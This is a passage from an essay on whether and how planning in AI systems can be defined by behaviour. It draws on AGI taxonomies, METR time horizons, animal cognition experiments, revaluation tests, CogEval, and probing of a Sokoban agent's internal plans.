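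Block's argument therefore supports the claim that some processes don't count as planning, or at least that a lookup table wouldn't if anyone could build one large enough. It doesn't show that planning requires a human-like process. Block considered the objection that he was prejudiced in favour of minds like ours, and replied that beings who process information very differently from us could still be intelligent. He disqualified his machine because it did so little processing. Breadth-first search is unlike human thought, but it does enough processing to avoid that objection.

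In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) make a more practical argument, that a test designed for people is valid only given background assumptions about those who take it. Their example is the false-belief task, which tests whether someone can tell that another person believes something untrue. Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that GPT-3 did about as well on these tasks as nine-year-old children. Tomer Ullman then made small changes that kept the need to reason about a false belief, and performance fell sharply. Psychologists would infer that a child who passes the original task can probably handle the changed one, because they know a good deal about how children come to understand other minds. They could not make the same inference about GPT-3 because they had no such knowledge of it.

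Konigsberg makes the more general point that people have only behaviour to rely on when they infer what is going on inside a machine. With another person, they also rely on a shared biology, a shared evolutionary history and a familiar course of development.

The premise is sound, and it is a good reason not to interpret a machine's score on the Tower of London as one would a person's. But it shows only that the machine's score needs other support, which can come from evidence other than resemblance to people. Konigsberg suggests altering inputs, checking whether an ability transfers to new domains, disabling parts of the network, and following how the ability develops during training. All of these could provide good evidence about a planner that works nothing like a person. Millière and Rathkopf reasonably suggest using the human case as a guide to what researchers should look for first,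 without setting conditions on what they may find.

### Taxonomies based on human abilities

An evaluator can also bring in a human standard through the choice of abilities to test. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built over a century by analysing how people's scores on different tests correlate. The list has ten broad abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 per cent.

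Planning comes under "on-the-spot reasoning" and counts for 1 per cent of the total. Hendrycks and colleagues define it as devising a sequence of actions to achieve a specific goal. Their sample question asks for a 14-day trip with four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik. The traveller must meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14, and the only direct flights go to and from London. The stays fit into 14 days only if each travel day counts for both cities. London has to come in the middle because of the flights, and Bucharest has to come last because of the friend's dates, so the traveller spends days 1 to 7 in Reykjavik, days 7 to 10 in London and days 10 to 14 in Bucharest. Anyone can check this answer without knowing how the system found it, so the definition of planning is functional even though the taxonomy is based on human abilities. GPT-4 scored nothing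 for planning, and GPT-5 got the full 1 per cent.

The description of on-the-spot reasoning does add a condition on process. The problems should be ones that a system can't solve using only habits and scripts it has already learned. This excludes pure recall but allows every other method.

Elsewhere Hendrycks and colleagues come closer to requiring a human process. They want to know whether a system has the underlying abilities that people have, not just whether it completes tasks through "compensatory strategies". They call it a "capability contortion" when a system makes up for poor long-term memory by keeping everything in a very long input.

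Their case against this workaround is mostly about results. They say it is expensive and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If so, an evaluator could expose the weakness with a longer task, without knowing how human memory works. If the workaround never failed on any task, the only remaining objection would be that people do it differently, and Millière and Rathkopf call that inference chauvinism. The list of human abilities may also fit a machine badly because, as Freiesleben concedes, abilities may be related differently in language models.

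Hendrycks and colleagues are defining *human-level* AI, so they can fairly use a human list to compare a machine with a person. That doesn't justify using the list to decide whether the machine can plan.

### A human yardstick is not a human process

In Levels of AGI, Morris and colleagues rule out conditions on process but grade systems entirely by comparing their performance with people's. "Competent" performance means reaching at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Burnell and colleagues also compare results with people's in DeepMind's later framework.

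A system's level depends heavily on which people it is compared with. A system that schedules building work better than 60 per cent of professional schedulers is Competent on this scale, though it might beat almost everyone in the general population. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of rival definitions of AGI, gives the framework only partial marks for testability, because the framework describes what future benchmarks should be like but supplies no tests, and because the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail. An evaluator could correct both faults without looking inside any system.

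METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can do take people. It pays software engineers to attempt its 228 tasks, mostly to do with software, and times them. The "human time" of a task is the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR couldn't get valid timings and used an expert's estimate instead. Each AI system attempts the tasks several times, and its *50% time horizon* is the human time of tasks it has an even chance of completing.

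Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the statistics. METR's original method assumes that a system's chance *p* of completing a task with human time *t* follows

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*,

where α is higher for more capable systems and β says how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. An even chance makes the left side zero, so the horizon is *t* = 2^(α/β). GPT-4's is about 4 minutes. That doesn't mean GPT-4 works for 4 minutes, as the method ignores how long the AI takes. Nor does it mean that GPT-4 goes about the task as an engineer would. Human time is only a label for the difficulty of the task, much as horsepower describes an engine that contains no horses.

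The even success rate at a system's 50% horizon comes largely from a mix of tasks it reliably completes and tasks it reliably fails, not from an even chance on every task. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83 per cent of system-task pairings, the system either succeeded on every attempt or failed on every attempt. The standard model would predict about 60 per cent if attempts were independent.

METR published the chart in March 2025 and added points until May 2026. The last point, for Claude Mythos Preview, was 16 hours or more. On its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it can't reliably measure the strongest systems, at least until it has longer tasks.

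Nguyen and Fithian question the units as well. They reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems, replacing log₂ *t* in the formula with a flexible curve fitted to the data. The curve rises fairly steadily except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI systems than a 2-minute one. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller step than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates predicted held-out results better than METR's method. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and they find that the time a task takes people predicts its difficulty for AI systems well across the software tasks as a whole.

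Human time doesn't predict AI success everywhere. They report that METR itself found only a low correlation between the two on video-understanding tasks, and that Mertens and colleagues (2026) found human time a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant work. Measuring tasks by human time doesn't require a machine to work like a person, but it is informative only where the tasks that take people longest are also the hardest for the machine. There is less reason to expect this the more the machine's method differs from a person's.

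### The precedent from animal research

Researchers who study animals have argued about similar questions for decades. They began by requiring *autonoetic consciousness*, the awareness of oneself as existing in past and future time, which the psychologist Endel Tulving linked to thinking about one's own future. No experiment could show that an animal met this requirement, because birds and other animals can't describe these experiences the way people can.

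Tulving nevertheless proposed a test that needs no language. In an Estonian children's story, a girl dreams of a party where the guests are eating chocolate pudding, but she can't have any because she has no spoon. The next night she takes a spoon to bed. An animal would pass the spoon test if it obtained something it would need only later and elsewhere, when nothing in its current situation prompted it to. The *Bischof-Köhler hypothesis*, which Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis put forward in 1997, holds that only humans can act for a need they don't currently feel. It therefore predicts that animals will fail the test, since an animal that is full can't prepare for being hungry tomorrow.

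In 2003, Nicola Clayton, Timothy Bussey and Anthony Dickinson set conscious experience aside and proposed judging an animal's memory by its content (what happened, where and when), its structure (whether these elements form a single memory) and its flexibility (whether the animal can use it in new ways). Western scrub-jays, which hide food, did well by this standard. In an earlier experiment, jays that had learned that worms rot looked for their hidden worms after 4 hours but for their hidden peanuts after 124. Clayton and colleagues called this "episodic-like" memory, which avoided any claim about what the jays experienced, and they took the same approach to planning.

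Caroline Raby and colleagues (2007) tested whether scrub-jays plan. Each morning they put a jay in one of two rooms, alternating between them, and served breakfast in only one. One evening they gave the birds whole pine nuts and let them hide food in either room for the first time. The jays hid about three times as many nuts in the room without breakfast. In a second experiment, both rooms had breakfast, but of different foods, and the jays tended to store in each room the food it usually lacked.

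In a commentary, the psychologist Sara Shettleworth gave two requirements for genuine planning. The behaviour should be a new action or combination of actions, so that past rewards can't explain it, and it should suit a motivational state other than the animal's current one. She thought the jays met both. A sceptic could answer that a bird with a simple tendency to hide food wherever it has gone hungry would do the same in the first experiment. Jays have also evolved to hide food, so the result might be weak evidence about planning in general.

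Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath (2017) therefore chose tasks unrelated to storing food. They taught five ravens to open a box by dropping a stone into it. Later they showed the birds the box without a stone, then took the box away. An hour afterwards they offered a tray containing the stone and several useless objects, and 15 minutes after that they brought back the box. The ravens chose and used the stone successfully about 86 per cent of the time. In a similar task, where the birds had to keep a token and exchange it for food, the success rate was about 78 per cent. The ravens also succeeded with delays of up to 17 hours, and often chose the tool over a small piece of food.

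Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Suddendorf objected later that year that the ravens might not have been thinking about the future. Training had associated the stone and the token with food, but not the other objects on the tray, so a raven that just picked the most rewarding object would pass. Osvath and Kabadayi maintained in their reply that ravens do plan flexibly.

Johan Lind (2018) checked whether the objection could work by simulating a learner that has nothing except such associations. The model stores a strength *v* for making response *B* to stimulus *S*, and a learned value *w* for the stimulus itself. After each step, when stimulus *S*′ follows, it updates both:

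Δ*v*(*S*→*B*) = α_*v* [*u*(*S*′) + *w*(*S*′) − *v*(*S*→*B*)]

Δ*w*(*S*) = α_*w* [*u*(*S*′) + *w*(*S*′) − *w*(*S*)]

Here *u* is a stimulus's inborn value, which is high for food and about zero for a stone, and the two α's are learning rates. During training, food follows the use of the stone, so the stone's learned value rises. Getting hold of a stone then becomes rewarding in itself, which strengthens the response of picking one up. When the tray arrives, the model mostly picks the stone. It has no representation of the box's return, and because the value is attached to the stone, a 17-hour delay is no harder for it than a 15-minute one.

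The simulated birds reproduced the main patterns in the raven data and in a 2006 study by Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call, in which apes saved tools for later. Lind concluded that associative learning could completely account for both studies, but he didn't claim that it does. The ravens could have produced the same behaviour through a different process, and may well have been planning.

Clayton and her colleagues were right to drop the requirement of human-like experience. Without it, researchers could at least run experiments and argue about specific mechanisms. But the group's criteria excluded only the alternative explanations they had thought of. Requiring a new action rules out habit, and requiring a different motivational state rules out current hunger, but neither rules out choosing an object because it has become valuable in itself. Requiring a human-like process wouldn't have helped,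 because people also pick things up just because those things have been rewarding before.

A better test would offer the ravens a choice that learned value alone can't settle. Suppose they learn to open two boxes, each with its own tool, and get equally good food from both. The experimenters then show them one box, take it away, and offer both tools. Lind's model would choose at random, because the tools have equal learned value and the model keeps no record of which box it was last shown. A bird that consistently takes the right tool is using information about what is coming. It would pass whether it did this by imagining the box or by some other method that no human uses.

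AI researchers can run this kind of check more easily than biologists can. Before giving a planning test to the system they care about, they can train a simple agent with no lookahead and see whether it passes.

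## Can planning be defined by behaviour alone?

A functional definition of planning has to exclude large lookup tables and learners like Lind's simulated ravens without referring to their internal workings, so it can rely only on the choice of tests and the rules for counting a success. Some of those rules would apply to any capability, and the philosophers Harding and Sharadin have worked them out for language models. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, they propose that a model can do something if and only if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". They adapt this from an old analysis of human abilities, on which a person can swim if she would do so were she to try.

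### Succeeding when the system "tries"

Harding and Sharadin start from a deliberately poor test, in which an evaluator asks a model one question and credits it with the ability if it answers correctly. They use this test's faults to identify three requirements: reliability, a distinction between competence and performance, and non-coincidence.

In their main example, an evaluator tests whether Kevin can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. One correct verdict could be luck, so he has to be right across a range of vases. The same reasoning applies to UNIFORM, an imaginary model that picks every word or piece of a word at random. It has some chance of giving any answer, so if one success were enough, it would count as able to do almost anything. A program can also pass a planning test by luck. One that makes random legal moves has a 1 in 54 chance of solving the earlier three-block puzzle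 in three moves.

Kevin may also fail because the room is dark, but he still has the ability. For a language model, conditions like lighting include the wording of the prompt and the rule for picking each next word from the model's scores. Harding and Sharadin count these as background conditions, not parts of the model. A model that succeeds reliably under one set of conditions can therefore still have the ability when it fails under another.

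Reliable success is still not enough. Kevin might have memorised the label of every vase in the test, or he might be sorting them by wear in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding. Harding and Sharadin cite a real case, in which Tom McCoy and colleagues studied BERT, a language model that scored well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Simple shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, largely explained its scores. It did worse on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

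A model tries to add, in Harding and Sharadin's sense, if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding. This requires no will or effort. They suggest testing for it by changing the input. The output should change when the evaluator changes something relevant to the task, such as 23 to 24, but not when the change is irrelevant, such as writing "plus" for the + sign. A model told to say 57 fails because it ignores the new number. A model told to name a random number between 50 and 60 may also say 57, but it fails because its answer can change when only the wording does. A wrong answer can still be an attempt, provided it depends on the numbers and not on the wording.

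The evaluator then runs many questions under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that weren't attempts, and checks how often the rest succeed. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when few outputs are left. If a model attempts only 10 of 1,000 block puzzles and solves nine, its 90 per cent success rate is weak evidence that it can solve such puzzles.

For block puzzles, changing the target is a relevant change and renaming the blocks is an irrelevant one. But a puzzle can have several equally short solutions, and a system that plans well might switch from one to another when the blocks are renamed. The evaluator should therefore check that the new list of moves is valid and just as short, not that it is the same list.

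A more serious difficulty is that the account requires the model to succeed only under *some* set of background conditions, and allows any procedure for turning a question into a prompt. The procedure could run a search program on each puzzle and paste the solution into the prompt. A model that merely copied the solution would then solve every puzzle, and its output would change whenever the target did. An evaluator could catch this by altering the pasted solution but not the puzzle, though it is simpler to say in advance which prompts and tools the claim allows. Harding and Sharadin themselves suggest treating a model with very complex software around it as a new model.

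The lookup table for three-block puzzles passes all of these tests. Its answers are reliable and change with the target, and they don't depend on the names if a program translates the names first. Harding and Sharadin would probably accept this result, since they think it fair to say that Kevin can detect forgeries if he has memorised every Ming vase. But being able to solve three-block puzzles is not obviously the same as planning, so the definition also needs signs specific to planning.

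### Signs of planning in an agent with no built-in model

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) doubt that a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly, as definitions that require explicit lookahead may do. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, they propose instead to judge planning by three measurable properties: how well an agent copes with new situations, how little data it needs, and whether it does better with more time to compute.

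They tested an agent that had neither a built-in model of its environment nor a search algorithm. The agent was a neural network with a memory laid out like the game board, and it learned from rewards alone. Before each move, the main version passed its input through a stack of three modules three times. The hardest of its games was Sokoban, in which the player pushes four boxes onto targets in a 10 × 10 grid. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into the wrong corner makes the level impossible to solve.

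After a billion steps of training, the agent solved 99 per cent of new Sokoban levels. Networks whose design copied the structure of a planning algorithm solved 84, 57 and 56 per cent. On levels with seven boxes, which were not used in training, the agent's success rate fell by 3.5 per cent, compared with 18.5 per cent for a smaller version. To measure data efficiency, Guez and colleagues limited the number of different levels used in training, but not the total amount of practice, since the agents repeated the same levels many times. With 10,000 levels instead of 900,000, the main agent did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on the training levels, and the smaller version did 33.5 points worse.

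To test the effect of thinking time, they made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The agents saw nothing new during these steps, but their success rate on a harder set of levels rose by about 5 per cent. A simpler network that had memory but lacked the board-like layout didn't improve. Bush and colleagues confirmed the benefit for their own agent of this type on 1,000 medium and 1,000 hard levels. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes a level that the agent can make unsolvable with its first push, and six extra steps prevent this mistake. The benefit of extra time didn't correlate with the number of positions that A\*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine, so the network probably works differently from A\*.

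Success on new levels is weaker evidence of planning than it looks. Two ordinary image-processing networks, with no memory from one move to the next, solved 96 and 92 per cent of new levels. Either these networks also plan, or most of the levels don't require planning. The benefit from extra time is more informative, because a lookup table returns the same answer however long it runs. But a network that sharpens a blurred picture over several passes also does better with more passes, and it isn't planning. Some planners don't benefit from extra time either. Breadth-first search gains nothing from it once it has found the shortest solution. It also needs no training data, whereas another planner might need a lot to learn its model. Guez and colleagues' criteria are therefore better treated as evidence of planning than as parts of its definition.

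### Changing the rewards or the map

A revaluation test comes closer to measuring what planning is for. After an agent has learned a task, researchers change the goal or the effects of actions and check whether the agent's choices adjust at once. The change comes late in the route, and the agent can't repeat the whole route before choosing again.

Suppose an agent has explored a building many times. From the lobby it can enter room 1, which leads to room 3 and then to room 5, where there is $10. Or it can enter room 2, which leads to room 4 and then to room 6, where there is $50. Three kinds of system would all choose room 2.

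One system stores a single number for each choice, here 10 for room 1 and 50 for room 2. These numbers are cached action values, which a model-free learner learns from past rewards.

Another system uses the successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993. For each pair of states it stores M(*s*, *s*′), the number of visits to *s*′ it expects after starting in *s*, with later visits discounted by a factor γ for each step. It stores the reward R(*s*′) of each state separately and calculates the value of a state as

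V(*s*) = Σ over *s*′ of M(*s*, *s*′) R(*s*′).

With no discounting (γ = 1), M(room 1, *s*′) is 1 for rooms 1, 3 and 5 and 0 for the others. Of those three rooms, only room 5 contains money, so V(room 1) = 1 × 10 = 10. In the same way, V(room 2) = 50.

The third system stores a model of which room each door leads to and what each room contains. It calculates nothing in advance. When it has to choose, it traces both routes and compares the money at the end.

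Now the experimenter puts the agent directly into room 3. It walks to room 5 and finds 100 dollars there instead of 10. The experimenter then puts it into room 4, and it finds the usual 50 dollars in room 6. Back in the lobby, it should choose room 1. The system with cached values doesn't, because it has not entered room 1 since the change and its value for that choice is still 10. The system with a successor representation updates the reward for room 5 and computes V(room 1) = 1 × 100 = 100, so it chooses room 1, as does the system that searches its model.

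In a separate test, the experimenter leaves the money as it was at the start and changes the doors. The agent finds that room 3 now leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. Again it should choose room 1, which now leads to the 50 dollars. The successor representation gets this wrong. It can learn from the visit that room 3 leads to room 6, but it still predicts that room 1 leads to room 5 until the agent has walked through from room 1 again.

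| System | Values of rooms 1 and 2 after the reward change | Choice | Values of rooms 1 and 2 after the doors change | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached action values | 10 and 50 | Wrong | 10 and 50 | Wrong |
| Successor representation | 100 and 50 | Right | 10 and 50 | Wrong |
| Search over a model | 100 and 50 | Right | 50 and 10 | Right |

The algebra shows why. Write **r** for the list of rewards and T for the table of probabilities that each state follows another under the agent's usual behaviour. As *Reward Bases* sets out, the values are the rewards now plus the discounted rewards at each later step:

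V = **r** + γT**r** + γ²T²**r** + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …)**r** = M**r**.

M does not include rewards, so a new reward takes effect immediately. But its entries combine transitions over many steps, so changing one door makes many of them wrong.

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* notes that researchers have traditionally treated adjustment to a change in either rewards or transitions as a sign of model-based learning. The successor representation shows that this criterion is too broad. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* points out that a system can learn M by the same trial-and-error methods that model-free learners use. An evaluator who wants to exclude the successor representation therefore has to change the transitions as well as the rewards.

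It also fails after some reward changes. Suppose room 3 has a second door, which leads to room 7. Room 7 was always empty, so the agent learned to ignore that door. Later the experimenter puts the agent in room 3, and it finds 100 dollars in room 7. According to its stored predictions, entering room 1 never leads to room 7, so the new money adds nothing to the value of room 1. A system that searches its model doesn't have this problem. This kind of change is called policy revaluation, because the agent has to change what it does in the middle of the route as well as at the start.

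### People adjust less well to changed transitions

*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) reports tests of this kind on people. In one experiment, 58 participants learned sequences of three images that ended in different rewards, and said which starting image they preferred. They then saw only the later parts of the sequences, with either the rewards or the transitions swapped, and stated their preference again. Participants adjusted to both kinds of change, but they adjusted less and answered more slowly when the transitions had been swapped. A second experiment, in which participants chose their own way through the rooms of a castle, showed the same difference.

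None of the three systems in the table would produce this pattern alone. A system with cached values would adjust to neither change, and one that searches a correct model would adjust equally to both. One that uses the successor representation would not adjust to swapped transitions. Momennejad and colleagues proposed that people combine the successor representation with search, but there is at least one other explanation. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulated a model-based learner with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. Such a learner could also do worse after transition changes, because its model of the doors is out of date. The 2017 experiments included policy revaluation, in which only rewards change, partly to address this possibility.

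Whichever explanation is right, a definition that required perfect adjustment to changed transitions would exclude some human planning. It makes more sense to treat adjustment as a matter of degree and to state how much of it is needed to claim that a system plans.

Failing these tests is also hard to interpret, because systems that certainly use a model can fail them. Earlier researchers found that three model-based agents, MuZero, PlaNet and Dreamer v2, did not adapt flexibly to a local change in rewards. As in the two-step task, an agent that plans with a mistaken model can look model-free, so failing a revaluation test does not show that an agent isn't planning.

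### CogEval and language models

The report on those three agents comes from one of the first attempts to give revaluation tests to language models. Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) converted the human experiments into text in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*. They say they are testing for an ability in the functional sense and don't assume that the models are human-like. They use "cognitive map" to mean a representation of how the parts of a task or environment are connected.

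One of their prompts describes the six-room building above and asks which room to choose. For a reward change, the prompt adds that the reader lands in room 3, enters room 5 and finds 100 dollars. For a transition change, it adds that the door of room 3 now leads to room 6 and the door of room 4 to room 5. Other prompts use six different maps and replace rooms with people or objects. The researchers ran each prompt 30 times at each of three randomness settings on OpenAI's models, and once per setting on the other models.

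GPT-4, the strongest model overall, averaged 0.67 out of 1 on reward changes, 0.60 on transition changes and 0.21 on policy revaluation. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.57, 0.59 and 0.18. These averages cover several maps, so they have no single chance level, but guessing would be right half the time on the six-room building.

The clearest failures came on maps with dense clusters of rooms. Models could list which rooms were connected, so lack of information about the map doesn't explain why they invented doors, took long detours or went in circles when asked for a route. When asked for the shortest path to a room in the next cluster, GPT-4 failed all 30 times at the lowest randomness setting and succeeded at most 10 per cent of the time at the others. Size alone doesn't explain the failures either, because models often did worse on a map with 15 rooms than on a better-connected one with 16. Instructions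 to use breadth-first search helped on some tasks, but not consistently.

Momennejad and colleagues concluded that these models had no ready-made ability to plan. They suggested that the models did better on small maps because the prompt already listed every route, so only one step needed changing. This is plausible, and it also exposes a weakness in the text version of the test. A person in the original experiment learned the values first and met the change later, so outdated values could cause errors. A language model reads the map, the rewards and the change together, so it may have no stored values that could be outdated. Its similar scores on reward and transition changes are therefore weak evidence about whether it uses anything like a successor representation. To recreate the original test, an evaluator could train a model on the building, train it further on the later rooms only,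 and then ask it about the lobby.

CogEval's scores also come from 2023 models, so they aren't evidence about current ones. A later study of cognitive maps had more positive results, though it didn't test revaluation. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave 11 models two facts, such as "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has daughter Carol", and asked about relations the facts implied but didn't state. Models with more than about ten billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) mostly answered correctly across 14 kinds of task. They still did when random three-letter strings replaced the names, which is an irrelevant change in Harding and Sharadin's sense. But combining two facts is much easier than finding a route through a dense map, so the study doesn't show that these models would pass CogEval's harder tasks.

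### What a finite set of tests leaves open

Together, the requirements so far form a fairly demanding functional definition. A system plans, over a stated range of tasks and under stated background conditions, if it reliably reaches goals in situations new to it whenever it "tries" to, and if its early choices adjust when the goal, the rewards or the effects of actions change later in the route. It must adjust without first repeating the whole route. The three-block lookup table meets this definition only if the range is tiny, and cached values and the successor representation fail the last requirement.

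Several quite different systems still pass. One searches its model in the lobby. Another replays remembered steps between the change and the choice, updates its cached values, and only looks them up in the lobby. Both choose room 1 after the doors change. Under the definitions from reinforcement learning, both planned, because both used a model to improve their choices, but only the first planned at decision time.

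No finite set of tests can rule out every rival explanation, because a system could store the answers to exactly those questions and fail on everything else. Harding and Sharadin accept that behavioural evidence never fully determines which explanation of an output is best. They add that a behavioural test can't separate two capabilities that would produce the same behaviour in all conditions, so an evaluator may then have to look inside the model. Qin and colleagues did this with the family questions. They swapped parts of a model's internal activity between prompts and found evidence that the models mainly stored each stated relation separately and combined them when a question required it. Correct answers alone would also have been consistent with a model that worked out the whole family tree in advance.

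A defender of the functional definition can repeat the reply to Konigsberg that wider tests leave fewer rival explanations. If the evaluator asks the question immediately after changing the doors, a system that rehearses has no time to do so. Larger maps make it harder to succeed with stored answers. Suppose there are three stages of ten rooms, each room leads to one room at the next stage, no two lead to the same one, and the final rooms hold ten different rewards. The two sets of connections and the rewards can each be arranged in 10! ways, which gives about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ cases. A system that succeeds on a random sample of these cases almost certainly isn't retrieving stored answers. It must be using the connections in some way, which is most of what a broad mechanistic definition would require.

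This reply is strong within the range that the evaluator samples from. If two systems do equally well across that range, someone who wants only a functional definition has no reason to say that only one of them plans. But the evaluator can design tests to rule out only those rival explanations that someone has thought of, as the dispute over the ravens showed. Behaviour within the range also doesn't show how a system will behave outside it, where a system that searches and a system that rehearses may fail in different ways.

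The Sokoban agent does better after standing still, so it must be computing something useful in the meantime, but its scores don't show whether it is working out future moves. Bush and colleagues looked inside the network for representations of those moves.

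## What does planning look like inside game-playing networks?

Before looking for plans inside the Sokoban agent, Bush and colleagues defined a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

This definition is mechanistic, and each of its conditions excludes a kind of system that could pass a test based only on good behaviour. A reactive policy that works out only its next move forms no plan. A lookup table that stores whole lists of moves has plans of a sort and acts on them, but it never evaluates them. A network might also work out a good route but choose its moves in some other way, so that the plan doesn't influence them. The definition does not require a human-like process, and it leaves open how the agent predicts consequences.

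### The agent and its memory

Bush and colleagues trained a *deep repeated ConvLSTM* (DRC), a type of agent that Guez and colleagues had introduced. It plays on an 8 × 8 board and has three layers of memory, each with 32 numbers for every square. To update a layer, the network combines the numbers at each square with those at neighbouring squares, using the same small grids of weights (*kernels*) across the whole board. The network makes three passes through the layers before each move, and each pass is called a *tick*.

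This agent also learned from rewards alone. It received one point for each box it pushed onto a target, ten for finishing the level, and a small penalty for every step. After 250 million steps of training, it solved 97.3 per cent of levels it had not seen before.

### Reading future moves from the memory

If the agent plans, its memory should contain information about what it is going to do. Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would store this information square by square, and they defined two labels for each square. One gives the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other gives the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Each label is up, down, left, right or never. Because the labels describe what the agent went on to do, the researchers could fill them in only after a game had ended.

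They then trained probes, simple classifiers that try to predict the labels from the agent's memory during the game. The smallest probes take the 32 numbers at one square, **g**, and compute a score for each possible label *k*:

*l*ₖ = **w**ₖ · **g**.

Here **w**ₖ is a list of 32 weights that the probe learns from examples, and the probe predicts the label with the highest score. Five labels need only 160 weights, so the probe has little capacity to compute a route by itself.

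These probes did far better than similar ones given the board instead of the memory. Probes given a 3 × 3 patch of memory did only slightly better than those given one square, so the information about a square's future is mostly at that square. The board probes were at a disadvantage, because they were given nine squares at most, while the memory at one square can draw on the whole board. The comparison still shows that the network has computed something about its later moves and stored it where a very simple classifier can find it.

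Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions mostly form connected paths from boxes to targets. The arrows don't show which box the agent will push first, so they aren't quite a sequence of actions. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores a separate entry for each action up to ten steps ahead. Probes for these entries had 64 times as many weights and took a whole layer of memory as input, but they did only a little better than probes given the board. The agent seems to represent where it and the boxes will go more than when, so it meets the condition of forming plans only if a plan can leave some of the order open.

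### How the plan changes before the agent moves

The arrows change from tick to tick. In many levels, several paths grow at once. They grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets until they meet, which computer scientists call bidirectional search. It suits Sokoban because a level shows both where the boxes are and where they have to go.

Evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes from levels where the obvious route doesn't work. In one, the arrows at first show a box going down through a corridor to the nearest target, but a box in the corridor would block the agent from reaching the squares it has to push from. Over the next few ticks, a longer route that works replaces this one. In other levels, the researchers added a wall across the agent's planned route after the game had begun, and the arrows changed to show a new route. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route,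 the arrows changed in only three of five examples. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent may treat some routes as complete and stop searching.

These cases do look like evaluation, because a network that only sharpened a first guess wouldn't replace one route with a different one. But they are a few examples from levels designed by hand to make the plans easy to see, and they don't show how often the agent drops a bad plan. The claim that the agent evaluates and revises plans is also separate from the claim that it represents the future. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), a study of AI agents doing research, lists the two separately when it breaks the Sokoban finding into claims that can be checked individually.

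Bush and colleagues measured how plans develop. They made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and ran the probes after each tick. The decoded plans steadily became better matches for what the agent later did. An agent settling on a bad plan would show the same rise, but this agent also succeeded more often after standing still, which suggests that its plans also improved.

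The two effects appear at about the same stage of training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million steps, up to 50 million. The copies whose plans were easiest to decode also gained the most from extra time. This is weaker evidence than the rest because many things about a network improve together as it trains.

### Steering the agent by changing its plan

To test whether the agent uses the plan that the probes found, Bush and colleagues changed it and watched what the agent did, which is a causal intervention. To make the memory at a square represent label *k*, they added the probe's weights for that label to the numbers stored there:

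**g**′ = **g** + **w**ₖ.

The researchers designed two kinds of level with a short route and a long one. In Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent can walk to the boxes by either route. In Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes are next to their targets and the agent can push the fourth along either route. They made 25 levels of each kind, then rotated and reflected them to get 200. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added "never" to squares on that route and a direction to one square at the start of the long route. They counted the intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with the weights of untrained, random probes, scaled to a similar size.

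| Layer changed | Agent-Shortcut, trained probe | Agent-Shortcut, random probe | Box-Shortcut, trained probe | Box-Shortcut, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random probes varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. Some random changes probably disrupted the short route enough to leave the long one as the only alternative. The result for boxes in the first layer is the least convincing, since the trained probes succeeded only 25 percentage points more often than the random ones. In the third layer the gaps are about 71 and 77 points, too large for general disruption to explain.

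Bush and colleagues marked only the start of the long route, so the agent had to work out the rest. In the examples they give, the decoded arrows switch to the long route before the agent has travelled it. This suggests that the experiment changed the agent's plan, although writing "never" on the short route may also have changed what the agent perceives, as putting up a wall would.

### The circuit that builds the plan

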